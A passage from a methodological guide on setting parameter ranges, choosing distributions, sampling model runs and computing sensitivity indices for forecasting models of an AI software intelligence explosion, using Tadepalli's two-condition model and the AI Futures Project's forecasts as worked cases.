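The intervals are not directly comparable. The one for language models excludes returns of 1 or less, but only at the 90 percent level. If it is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.96 to 3.6, which includes 1. For reinforcement learning, Chan and colleagues report a 90 percent interval of 0.38 to 2.71.

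Two of the estimates also concern computer vision, so counting both gives that field double weight. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden adjusted their estimates upwards to allow for gains in capability, so their figure of 1.2 reflects more than measured efficiency.

An estimate of returns can depend more on the measure of research effort than on the field. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 measures effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design feature that owes a lot to computer vision. Measured by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, effort grows by 1.15 log points a year, while efficiency grows by 1.1. This gives returns of 0.96, about half the 1.89 for the same field. But this measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on, which has probably grown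 more slowly, so the true returns could be higher.

Step 2 also means checking which inputs grow in the model. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of researchers grows but the stock of chips does not. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input. If extra researchers can partly make up for missing experiments, with an elasticity of exactly 1, only a third of r counts. The estimate of 1.89 then falls to 0.63, and even the top of its interval falls to 1.07. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives a separate condition for an elasticity of exactly 1.

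This correction should be a separate setting in the model, even though a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r would include both 0.63 and 1.89. With only the range, readers could not tell whether a run at 0.63 represents ideas being hard to find or chips being scarce, and a policy that restricts chips affects only the second.

Chan and colleagues list further reasons why the estimates could be wrong. Computing power grew throughout the period, so some gains credited to software may have depended on larger training runs, which would make r too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training run, which would make r too low. Nobody has measured either error, so together they justify a range wider than any single estimate's interval, but not a shift in one direction. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, is a reasonable choice.

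### How the distribution shifts weight between slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff studies commonly spread their draws in one of three ways:

- **Uniform.** Intervals of equal width get equal numbers of draws, so as many values of r fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3.
- **Log-uniform.** Intervals with equal ratios get equal numbers of draws, so as many fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2.
- **Log-normal.** The logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Most draws fall near the middle and a few fall far out, with no hard limit.

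The table applies each to the range 0.4 to 3.6. For the log-normal distribution, this range contains 95 percent of the draws.

| Distribution of r | Middle value | Below 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.0 | 19% | 31% | 50% |
| Log-uniform | 1.2 | 42% | 32% | 27% |
| Log-normal | 1.2 | 37% | 45% | 18% |

In the one-equation model without a ceiling, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, r = 2 produces a complete runaway in about 15 months. Half of the uniform draws reach that point sooner, but fewer than a fifth of the log-normal draws do, even though all three distributions are based on the same two bounds.

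Another problem with the uniform distribution is that the results depend on whether the analyst samples r or β, which equals 1/r when λ is 1. Uniform draws of r put 81 percent of runs above the explosion threshold, while uniform draws of β over the corresponding range put 33 percent there. A log-uniform distribution gives 58 percent either way, which makes it the better default for a ratio such as r. A uniform distribution suits quantities with natural end points, such as a share between 0 and 1.

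An exploratory study can also leave out the probability distribution. The analyst spreads the sampled values evenly across the range and reports which values make a policy fail, rather than how often it fails. This is safer when the bounds come from a dispute over definitions, because there is no data on how likely each definition is to be right.

### A worked case with six inputs

Tadepalli gives a range and a distribution for each input to the two explosion conditions. Growth rates are in log points per year.

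| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution | Where the bounds come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Log-normal | Four pooled sources |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Log-uniform | Top: experiment computing power counted as an input. Bottom: mirror image of the top |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Log-normal | METR's confidence interval for the trend since 2023 |
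| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Uniform | Confidence interval for algorithmic progress |
| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Log-uniform | Bottom: fit to tasks over one hour. Top: real open-source issues |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Uniform | Bottom: no substitution. Top: upper end of GATE's range |

These ranges represent different kinds of uncertainty. The range for the time horizon covers only statistical error around one trend. It excludes the slower 2019–2025 trend of about 1.29 log points a year, so the draws don't cover the possibility that the recent speed-up ends. The range for k is more informative. Its bounds come from a different cut-off and a different dataset, so it includes the effect of the analyst's choices.

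The lower bound for staff growth has no source. Tadepalli set it as far below the baseline as the upper bound is above it, on a log scale. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew far more slowly than this bound, at 0.21 log points a year. Leaving that figure out can be defended, because frontier laboratories have grown much faster than the rest of the sector. Writing down the reasons lets readers find such a choice and try the alternative.

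The choice of distribution can also shift the centre of the results. The middle of the log-uniform range for k is 0.99, below the baseline of 1.31. The middle of the range for σ is 0.42 instead of 0.61, while the software share rises from 0.46 to 0.51. With every input at the middle of its distribution, the capability returns are 1.9, compared with 3.45 in the baseline calculation. This explains most of the gap between Tadepalli's baseline and the median of 2.01 across the draws. It takes a minute to compare the middle of each distribution with the best estimate, and any difference should be deliberate.

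### The estimate that disappears in the average

The range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02, although one of its four sources gives 0.09. Tadepalli's appendix has enough detail to work out how the range came to exclude that value.

| What the source measures | Rate | Published interval | Spread (standard deviation of the logarithm) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run a model with a fixed score | 1.17 | 0.43–1.91 (90%) | 0.45 | 1/2 |
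| Computing power to train a language model | 0.99 | 0.58–1.85 (95%) | 0.29 | 1/6 |
| Computing power to train an image classifier | 0.92 | 0.33–2.08 (95%) | 0.47 | 1/6 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | None | 0.29 (borrowed) | 1/6 |

Tadepalli averages the four rates to get 0.92 and the four spreads to get 0.40. In a log-normal distribution with that centre and spread, 95 percent of draws fall within a factor of 2.2 of the centre, or between 0.42 and 2.02.

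The spread therefore reflects the uncertainty in each source's own estimate, but not how much the estimates differ. If the lowest estimate were 0.92 instead of 0.09, the spread would be the same. The low estimate pulls the centre down from 1.08 to 0.92, yet fewer than one draw in 100 million would be as low as 0.09.

Other ways of pooling give quite different answers. One common method, which gives more weight to sources with narrow intervals, would put the centre at about 0.54 and the efficiency returns at 0.63. Tadepalli rejects this method for the sound reason that the lowest source has no interval of its own and shouldn't get extra weight from a borrowed one.

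Another option is to pick one source for each draw, using the same weights, and then take a value from that source's own interval. The 95 percent range then runs from about 0.07 to 2.5. With staff growth held at 0.86, the share of draws with efficiency returns above 1 stays just under 60 percent. But a sixth of the draws now have almost no efficiency progress, a case that never appears in the averaged version.

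The case for including 0.09 depends on what happens when the stock of chips stops growing. Gains that came from matching new methods to ever larger training runs could stop, which would make 0.09 the most relevant of the four figures. But a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would still operate at a very large scale, so new methods that need scale could still produce gains. The figure also concerns training rather than the cost of running AI. It is probably too low as a central estimate, but nobody can rule out a value close to it.

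An exploratory study should therefore run the 0.09 case, preferably as a separate set of runs. Extending the main range down to 0.09 would mostly add values between 0.09 and 0.42 that no source gives as its estimate. The separate runs won't contain an explosion, since the efficiency returns reach only 0.14 even with the slowest staff growth in the table. They show the drawbacks of a policy when the explosion it guards against never happens.

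### A bound that comes from the model

Tadepalli sets the lower bound for σ at 0, in line with Whitfill and Wu's result for near-frontier experiments, and takes the upper bound of 0.83 from GATE. Whitfill and Wu's other estimate, 2.58, is outside the range because Tadepalli's equations require σ to be below 1. At 1 or above, plentiful AI labour can make up for the tasks that only people can do, and the capability condition always holds.

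Excluding the 2.58 estimate is fair because it measures substitution between researchers and computing power for experiments, not between tasks. But the evidence for the lower bound comes from the same study and has the same weakness.

In this model the cut-off has little effect on the result. Even if σ were above 1 in every draw, the share of Tadepalli's draws with an explosion would rise only from 49 to 56 percent, because the other 44 percent fail the efficiency condition.

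The upper bound on σ matters much more in a model where σ measures how easily researchers and computing power substitute for each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If both inputs start out equally important, the limit is 2 to the power σ/(1 − σ), which is about 3 at σ = 0.61 and 512 at σ = 0.9. A small change in the upper bound can therefore determine whether the study includes any very fast takeoffs.

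Even 0.83 may be too low for this simple formula. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. The author found this persuasive, but less so against models in which near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. An analyst who builds such a model should also use values above 1, with equations that allow them.

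### Inputs that depend on each other

Drawing each parameter separately can produce combinations that contradict the data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of λ, the exponent for duplicated work, and β, the rate at which ideas run out. Lowering λ from 1 to 3/4 attributes part of the historical decline in research productivity to duplicated work. Less of the decline is then due to ideas running out, so the estimate of β has to fall too.

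Suppose the data imply r = 1.2. Then λ = 1 requires β = 0.83, and λ = 0.5 requires β = 0.42. An analyst who draws λ and β independently from those ranges gets values of r from 0.6 to 2.4, although the data support only 1.2. Drawing r and λ and calculating β from them avoids this problem.

Efficiency growth and the software share of horizon growth both depend on how fast algorithms improve, but Tadepalli draws all six inputs independently, on the grounds that they come from unrelated data sources. In a cross-check, Tadepalli recalculates the software share using one of the four efficiency estimates, the 0.99 from language-model training, and gets 0.40. Independent draws can combine efficiency growth of 0.42 with a software share of 0.71, even though that share implies algorithmic progress of about 3.6 log points a year. Linking the two inputs would make the explosion conditions more likely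 to hold or fail together.

The AI Futures Project's model includes a link of this kind, assuming that if AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly at research taste. Partly for this reason, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to occur together in its results. In 17 percent of all simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last, by at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model. That share rises to 35 percent among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027.

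Kokotajlo is not sure that a later takeoff would be slower. If full automation comes late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast. Because the direction of the relationship is disputed, the study should run both versions. Otherwise, a government that assumes late takeoffs are slow might conclude that it can relax if nothing has happened by 2035.

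### Expert judgement

Some parameters have no data. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its values rest on evidence and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". For example, one parameter in its model is the time horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding. Kokotajlo asks whether one month at an 80 percent success rate would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years, which is 1,200 times as long. No experiment can settle the question before such a system exists.

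Guesses of this kind belong in the study, because leaving the parameter out means fixing it at some value without saying so. But the answers depend on how the analyst asks. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey in which answers differed greatly depending on whether AI researchers were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability. Asking an expert both ways shows how firm the opinion is. If several experts answer separately, their lowest and highest answers make better bounds than a margin around their average, which hides the disagreement.

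Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Within eight months of the *AI 2027* model's forecast, the new AI Futures model gave only a 9 percent chance of a superhuman coder arriving before the earlier model's median date. Eli Lifland had already moved his own median from December 2028 to 2030 because he distrusted the old model. He also adjusted the new model's forecast for the Automated Coder, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages.

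Forecasters can widen their final answer like this, but testing a policy requires complete model runs, so an analyst who distrusts the model has to widen its input ranges or add another model. Davidson could have widened his range for the limits of software, which he considers too narrow. That range rests on interviews and guesses, and a single comment can evidently move its bound. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he says that he included the possibility of further fundamental improvements after one reviewer raised it.

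### Values beyond past experience

A parameter that fits the past well can still be misleading when applied to a much larger change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, or roughly 36-fold in total. Automating AI research could multiply a laboratory's workforce a thousandfold almost at once.

The same paper considers two rules for how growth depends on the number of researchers. Growth rises with the 3/4 power of their number under one rule and only with the logarithm under the other. Increasing the number from a thousand to a million makes growth 178 times as fast at first under the power rule, but only twice as fast under the logarithmic one. A wider range for the exponent would still leave out the logarithmic rule, so the analyst has to add it as a separate model.

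A study also needs to limit how far it extends a trend. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's fast trend began in 2023, so in late 2026 this rule supports extending it for another three or four years. A study that runs to 2040 should let the trend slow down or speed up after that.

### Ranges that are too wide

The opposite mistake is to widen every range until the study can no longer rank policies. If the ceiling on software is high enough and r is large enough, progress is too fast for any policy that depends on human decisions to work. Adding these runs raises every policy's failure count without showing which is better.

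A quick calculation can show which bounds hardly affect the result before anyone spends weeks researching them. In the one-equation model with λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the runaway takes 11.4 months at r = 3.6 and 9.7 months at r = 10, and no value of r brings it below nine months. Small changes in r matter much more near the threshold, where the runaway takes 41 months at r = 1.2 and 139 months at r = 1.05. How many draws fall just above 1 is therefore more important than whether r could be 4 or 10.

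For bounds that do matter, two nested ranges work better than one. The inner range covers values with direct evidence, and the outer range adds values that nobody can rule out. If policy A does better than policy B throughout the inner range and worse only in part of the outer one, the decision-maker knows that B is the better choice only at some values without direct evidence. With a single wide range, the decision-maker would learn only that each policy is sometimes better.

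The analyst can also use historical data to narrow the ranges together instead of one by one. METR's estimates of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, for example, range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. The analyst can discard a set of parameter values that produces a tenfold acceleration by late 2026, even if each value looks plausible alone.

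## Sampling the ranges and finding which parameters matter

Once each parameter has a range, the analyst must choose which combinations of values to run. Even the six inputs in Tadepalli's model allow far more combinations than anyone could run.

### Three ways to choose the draws

A **grid** takes a few evenly spaced values of each parameter and runs every combination. Five values for each of six parameters make 5⁶ = 15,625 runs, and ten values make a million. Every added parameter multiplies the total. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. A grid with just two values for each would take 8.6 billion runs. Even the million-run grid has only ten values of each parameter, so it can locate a threshold no more precisely than the gap between neighbouring values. Grids work best for mapping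 two parameters while the others stay fixed.

**Random sampling**, also called Monte Carlo sampling, draws a new value for every parameter from its distribution for each run. Its precision depends on the number of runs, not the number of parameters. If a share p of n runs ends in an explosion, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share near one half, that is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 0.5 points with 10,000. Its weakness is that small samples can cover a range unevenly. With ten draws, there is a 35 percent chance that none comes from the top tenth of a parameter's distribution.

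**Latin hypercube sampling** prevents this clumping. For 1,000 runs, the analyst cuts each parameter's distribution into 1,000 equally likely slices, draws one value from each slice, and shuffles the values separately for each parameter before combining them. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) cites work showing that the method gives more accurate sensitivity estimates than plain random sampling. However, it guarantees an even spread only for each parameter, not for combinations of parameters.

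| Method | Runs for six inputs | What the runs provide |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid | 15,625 | Every combination of five values per input |
| Fine grid | 1,000,000 | Every combination of ten values per input |
| Random sampling | 10,000 | A share near one half, to within about one percentage point |
| Latin hypercube | About 4,000 | The same precision for the share of explosions in Tadepalli's model |

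The saving in the last row depends on the model. Latin hypercube sampling spreads samples evenly across each parameter's range, which cancels the sampling error that each parameter causes by itself. In Tadepalli's case, that error is about three fifths of the variance. The method saves little when parameters matter mainly in combination.

The number of runs also has to be large enough to reveal the rarest combination of parameter values worth finding. Suppose a policy fails only when three parameters are each in the worst fifth of their distributions. That happens in 0.8 percent of draws, so 1,000 runs would produce about 8 failures, too few to show what they have in common, while 10,000 runs would produce about 80.

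### What Tadepalli's draws gave

Tadepalli took 200,000 random draws of the six inputs and checked both explosion conditions in each. The table shows how often each combination occurred.

| | Capability returns above 1 | Capability returns 1 or below |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency returns above 1** | 49% (explosion) | 7% |
| **Efficiency returns 1 or below** | 37% | 7% |

When no explosion occurs, the reason is usually slow efficiency progress. The lower of the two returns in each draw has a median of 0.99, although the separate medians are 1.07 for efficiency and 2.01 for capability. An analyst who looked only at the separate medians would expect an explosion in the typical draw.

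Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws. Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49 percent, and there is good reason to agree. Both returns are divided by the growth of research effort, which cancels when they are compared, so the dispute over how to measure effort doesn't affect the result. The comparison still relies on the time-horizon method, though. Using Anthropic's figures on automated work instead gave capability returns of only about 0.8, which would make capability the bottleneck at the central estimate.

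### A share of draws is not a probability

With 200,000 draws, the standard error of the 49 percent is about a tenth of a percentage point, so another 200,000 draws from the same distributions would give almost the same share. The chance of an explosion is not known that precisely. Tadepalli warns against reading the share as a probability, because the distributions were meant to span the published evidence, and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model is right.

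The next table shows how much the share depends on the assumed growth of research effort. It fixes that growth at one value at a time and keeps Tadepalli's distribution for efficiency growth.

| Measure of research effort | Growth (log points per year) | Share of draws with efficiency returns above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier staff and computing power for experiments | 1.15 | 29% |
| Frontier staff | 0.86 | 57% |
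| Bottom of Tadepalli's range | 0.64 | 82% |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | Over 99% |

The evidence on efficiency is the same in every row. If a reader took these shares as probabilities, an accounting decision alone would move them from doubting that the condition holds to being nearly certain that it does.

The share of simulations that produce an outcome is a person's probability for that outcome only if they accept the distributions, the links between the inputs, and the model's equations as a fair summary of what they believe. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project come closer to meeting this condition because they choose parameter values to match their own views. In 38 percent of simulations of their December 2025 model, better research taste alone made each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed come faster than the last.

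Even so, they adjust the simulated shares. For example, Eli Lifland raised the figure for superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43 to 60 percent. He raised the one-year figure much less, from 26 to 30 percent, because the model leaves out hardware automation, which takes time and so helps most in takeoffs that would otherwise have taken several years. He also cited the chance that companies with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

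The project's later forecast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), added one such consideration to the model. Companies have to train a new AI system before they can benefit fully from better algorithms, and the model now simulates those training runs. This lowers the model's estimated chance of very fast takeoffs, so the 26 and 43 percent figures come from an older version.

One of the forecasters also adjusted individual simulations of the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecaster randomly assigned each simulation a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, to represent faster chip production. A quarter of the simulations also had a minimum of six months, to allow for unknown bottlenecks. This method makes the forecaster's judgement easier to see and vary than changing the final percentages would. But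 when a simulation is capped, its end date comes from the cap and not from the model's equations. An analyst testing a policy that restricts chips would need to model the chip supply itself.

### Why averages mislead near the threshold

In the one-equation model without a ceiling, a runaway happens only if ε is above zero. With a starting growth rate of g, it takes a time of:

T = 1/(ε · g)

Suppose g is 0.9 a year, close to Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth, and ε is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. A single run at the average ε, which is zero, shows steady exponential growth, but half of the draws produce runaway growth.

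Among the draws that run away, ε lies between 0 and 0.5, with a median of 0.25, so the median time to runaway is 1/(0.25 × 0.9), or about 4.4 years. The average time is infinite. A draw with ε = 0.01 takes 111 years, and one with ε = 0.001 takes 1,111 years. Each tenfold reduction in ε makes such draws ten times as rare but their times to runaway ten times as long, so each of the infinitely many reductions adds the same amount to the average.

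The computed average is always finite, which hides the problem. It is typically near 19 years with 1,000 draws that run away and near 35 with a million, rising by about five years for every tenfold increase in the number of draws. Someone who ran the study twice with different sample sizes could mistake the difference for a finding about AI.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let π(0) be the probability density of ε at zero. For large t, the share of explosive cases that take longer than t approaches:

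π(0) / (g · P(ε > 0) · t)

In the example, π(0) is 1 and P(ε > 0) is one half, so the share is 2.2/t, with t in years. After ten years, 22 percent of the explosive draws have not yet exploded, and after a hundred years 2.2 percent have not. The theorem requires only that the density of ε be continuous and above zero at the threshold. Most published intervals for r include 1, which corresponds to ε = 0, so any smooth distribution over one of those intervals gives an infinite average.

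Li and colleagues also consider a more realistic distribution for r, based on a published 90 percent interval of 0.727 to 2.094. About 74 percent of the distribution lies above 1. When r is above 1, the median time to runaway is 17.3 months, but 15 percent of cases take longer than five years and 7.4 percent take longer than ten. The long waits come from uncertainty about the parameter. New ideas also arrive at random in the model, but if ε is known, that randomness alone leaves the average time to runaway finite.

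Nothing real becomes infinite, so a finite milestone would be more realistic, but the average would still be infinite. For example, the time until growth is ten times as fast as at the start is always exactly 90 percent of T. Ending each run at a fixed date makes the average finite, but the average then depends on the date chosen. If the analyst counts every unfinished explosive draw as 30 years, the average is 8.0 years. With a limit of 100 years, it is 10.7 years. The median is 4.4 years in both cases.

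The study should therefore report medians, other quantiles and shares. Among the explosive draws in the example, the 10th percentile is 2.5 years and the 90th is 22 years. The share of draws that explode by a given deadline is often more useful for policy, and it can be calculated over all draws, including those that never explode.

| Runaway occurs within | Share of explosive draws | Share of all draws |
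|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 26% | 13% |
| 5 years | 56% | 28% |
| 10 years | 78% | 39% |
| 50 years | 96% | 48% |

A study can mislead readers through its choice of which column to quote. Only a quarter of all draws run away within 4.4 years, but "a median of 4.4 years" sounds as if half do.

### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest way to find out which parameters matter is to start from the central estimates, move one parameter at a time to each end of its range, and record how the result changes. With six parameters, this takes 13 runs, including one with every parameter at its central estimate. The table shows the results for Tadepalli's model.

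| Input | Returns it is tested on | Bottom of range | Top of range | Can it prevent the explosion alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | Efficiency | 0.5 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Growth of research effort | Efficiency | 1.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Tail index of task lengths, k | Capability | 1.4 | 4.9 | No |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | Capability | 1.3 | 7.9 | No |
| Software share of time-horizon growth | Capability | 2.3 | 5.3 | No |
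| Growth of time horizon | Capability | 2.8 | 4.2 | No |

By this test, the last four inputs have no effect on whether an explosion occurs. But in about 15 percent of the random draws, capability returns are too low for an explosion. This happens when several inputs are unfavourable together, such as when k and σ are both at the bottom of their ranges.

The starting point also matters. If the central estimate of efficiency growth were 1.3 instead of 0.92, even the fastest growth of research effort in the range would leave efficiency returns at 1.13, and that input would also seem harmless. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) adds that one-at-a-time tests cover a share of the possible combinations that shrinks rapidly as the number of parameters grows. When all six ranges are scaled to the same length, every such run lies inside a ball that takes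 up 8 percent of the space of combinations.

One-at-a-time tests can still show when a forecast depends on a single assumption. Kwa points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Nobody can measure that parameter well, since it describes time horizons far beyond those of existing systems.

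Kwa therefore proposed measuring how much AI speeds up research instead of extrapolating the time horizon. The AI Futures Project made a similar change in 2026 and now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder stage, which is then 21 months away. The effect of changing each estimate alone is:

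- A current uplift of 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, gives 44 months, and Anthropic's survey figure of 4 gives 13.
- A doubling time of 3.5 months gives 15 months.
- A required uplift of 32, the median in the full model, gives 25 months.

The most influential input is now the current uplift, which a company could measure with a good experiment. It is better for a forecast to depend on this than on the shape of a curve years ahead, even though today's estimates of uplift are poor.

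For a model with many parameters, the Morris method improves on the one-at-a-time test and needs relatively few runs. It repeats the test from several random starting points, usually between four and ten. Ten repetitions take 70 runs for six inputs and 340 for the AI Futures Model's 33. The average size of a parameter's effect shows how much the parameter matters, and a large spread between starting points shows that the effect is not linear or depends on other parameters. Because a yes-or-no result rarely changes with a small step, a takeoff study should apply the method to a continuous output, such as the lower of Tadepalli's two returns.

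### Sensitivity indices

Variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, use the whole range of every input at once. The index of an input is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input exactly:

S_i = 1 − E[Var(Y | X_i)] / Var(Y)

Y is the output and X_i is the input. Var(Y | X_i) is the variance of Y that remains once X_i is known, and E averages it over the possible values of X_i. For a yes-or-no output, Y is 1 if an explosion occurs and 0 otherwise, and its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in which an explosion occurs.

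Suppose an explosion occurs in 20 percent of draws where some parameter is below its median and in 80 percent of draws where it is above. Overall, an explosion occurs in 50 percent of draws, so the variance is 0.25. Within each half, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Knowing which half the parameter is in removes 36 percent of the variance, and knowing its exact value would remove at least as much.

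Tadepalli's indices for whether an explosion occurs are:

| Input | Index |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.45 |
| Growth of research effort | 0.11 |
| Tail index of task lengths | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.02 |
| Software share of time-horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Growth of time horizon | 0.00 |
| All inputs except efficiency growth, learned together | 0.24 |

The single indices add up to 0.61. The remaining 0.39 comes from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. The interactions are this large partly because the other inputs hardly matter when efficiency growth is slow. Practically none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth has an explosion. In the fastest fifth, 85 percent do, and the other inputs determine which ones.

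An input's total effect includes its interactions. If learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent of the variance, the remaining 76 percent would be due to efficiency growth, alone or in combination with the others. Its total effect is therefore 0.76, of which 0.31 comes from interactions.

Tadepalli concludes that getting better data on efficiency progress is the most valuable next step. The indices support this, but even perfect knowledge of efficiency growth would leave 55 percent of the variance, all of it due to the other five inputs. Those inputs seem minor while efficiency is unknown because in many draws efficiency growth is too slow for an explosion, whatever values the other inputs take.

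Calculating the indices takes more runs than estimating a share. In the usual scheme, which *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes, the analyst draws two independent tables of input values. For each input, the analyst copies the first table and replaces that input's column with the one from the second. Comparing outputs between tables shows the effect of changing only that input, or of changing all the others. With six inputs and n rows per table, the eight tables require 8n runs.

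According to Iooss and Lemaître, it can take 10,000 runs to estimate a single index to within 10 percent, although more evenly spread sequences of draws can sometimes cut that number tenfold. At 10,000 rows, six inputs need 80,000 runs. Tadepalli's formulas are fast enough for this, but a simulation that takes one second per run would need 22 hours, or four days with 33 parameters. The analyst can shorten this by first using the Morris method to find parameters that hardly matter, or by fitting a fast statistical approximation to the model and calculating the indices from that.

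### What a low index means

An index describes an input's effect on one output, over one set of ranges. The table shows how much the choice of output matters. Its first column repeats Tadepalli's indices. The other two columns use the same ranges, but their outputs are the logarithms of the two kinds of returns rather than whether both are above 1. Because the returns are products and ratios of the inputs, their logarithms are sums, so there are no interactions.

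| Input | Does an explosion occur? | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Growth of research effort | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Tail index of task lengths | 0.02 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.02 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Software share of time-horizon growth | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Growth of time horizon | 0.00 | 0 | 0.02 |

Substitution between tasks has an index of 0.02 in the first column but is the largest source of uncertainty about capability returns. A policymaker who wants to know whether limits on AI capability could prevent an explosion needs the third column, where efficiency growth has no effect.

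Ranges can change the ranking too. If Tadepalli's range for the growth of research effort kept the same kind of distribution but extended down to 0.21, the omitted figure for staff across the sector, that input would account for 60 percent of the variance in efficiency returns and efficiency growth for 40 percent. The finding that efficiency growth matters most therefore depends partly on omitting that figure. Better data can also change the ranking. If new measurements halved the spread of efficiency growth and nothing else changed, the index for the growth of research effort would rise from 0.15 to 0.42.

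Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, treat the indices' dependence on the chosen input distributions as a weakness to test for. They suggest giving each input a wide distribution, calculating the indices, and then checking how much the indices change when the distributions change. The check doesn't need new runs. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) explains that the analyst can reweight existing runs according to how likely they are under the new distribution. The first distribution should be wide because reweighting can't add values that were never sampled.

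A parameter can also have a low single index because its effects cancel out. In the one-equation model, ε equals λ(1 − 1/r), where λ is the exponent for parallel research. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 halves the time to runaway if r is 1.2, but makes progress fade faster if r is 0.8. Averaging over draws on both sides of the threshold can make λ seem unimportant, but its total effect would show that it matters. Before fixing a parameter to simplify a model, an analyst should therefore check that its total effect is close to zero, not just its single index.

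Iooss and Lemaître give a similar example from flood protection. In their simple river model, a regression on 100 runs attributed none of the variation in cost to the height of the dyke, but the Morris method showed that height had a strong effect. A higher dyke prevents flood damage but costs more to build, and a straight-line measure misses such opposing effects.

Kwa's simpler model has eight parameters and predicts when AI will automate 99 percent of AI research, with a median of 2032. Kwa varied each parameter in turn while sampling the others, and plotted the median date. Two parameters had the most effect: how fast ideas run out, and how large an efficiency gain it takes to automate more of the work. Varying either one alone keeps the date before 2036 over most of its range, and pushing the date later usually takes high values of both. In this model, an input's effect can also go from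 small to large depending on the assumption about chips.

The relative importance of labour and computing power barely affected the date. Kwa explains that both inputs grow quickly in the model, so it matters little which one drives progress. That explanation doesn't apply to a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed and all the growth has to come from labour. In that case, the weight on labour helps determine whether progress can speed up.

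With chips and human staff both fixed, the equations produce no explosion for any combination of values in Kwa's ranges. Progress would accelerate only if the exponent on labour, multiplied by the speed of automation, exceeded the rate at which ideas run out. The product is at most about 0.23, while ideas run out at a rate of at least 0.3. Every run would give the same answer, so there would be no variance to divide among the inputs and the analyst would learn nothing about their importance.

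The standard method for calculating these indices requires independent inputs, as Barbedienne and colleagues note. If two inputs share a cause, such as the speed of algorithmic progress, the analyst can sample that cause separately and calculate both inputs from it. The indices also cover only what the model contains. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so its indices cannot show how much experiments matter. An analyst with two model structures can treat the choice between them as another input, picking one at random for each run. If that choice has a large index, evidence about which structure is right will do more to reduce uncertainty about the result than more precise parameter estimates will.

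## Comparing policies and finding where they fail

Sensitivity indices show which uncertain quantity matters most, but a government can't control how fast ideas run out. Its choice is between policies, and a policy that works well in a slow takeoff may fail in a fast one. The next step is to run every policy through the model, compare the scores and look for what the failures have in common.

### Running every policy on the same draws

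Each policy should be run on the same draws, so three policies and 1,000 draws make 3,000 runs. If the model contains random events, such as the arrival of new ideas, those should also be the same for every policy. Otherwise a policy can look better because it had luckier draws.

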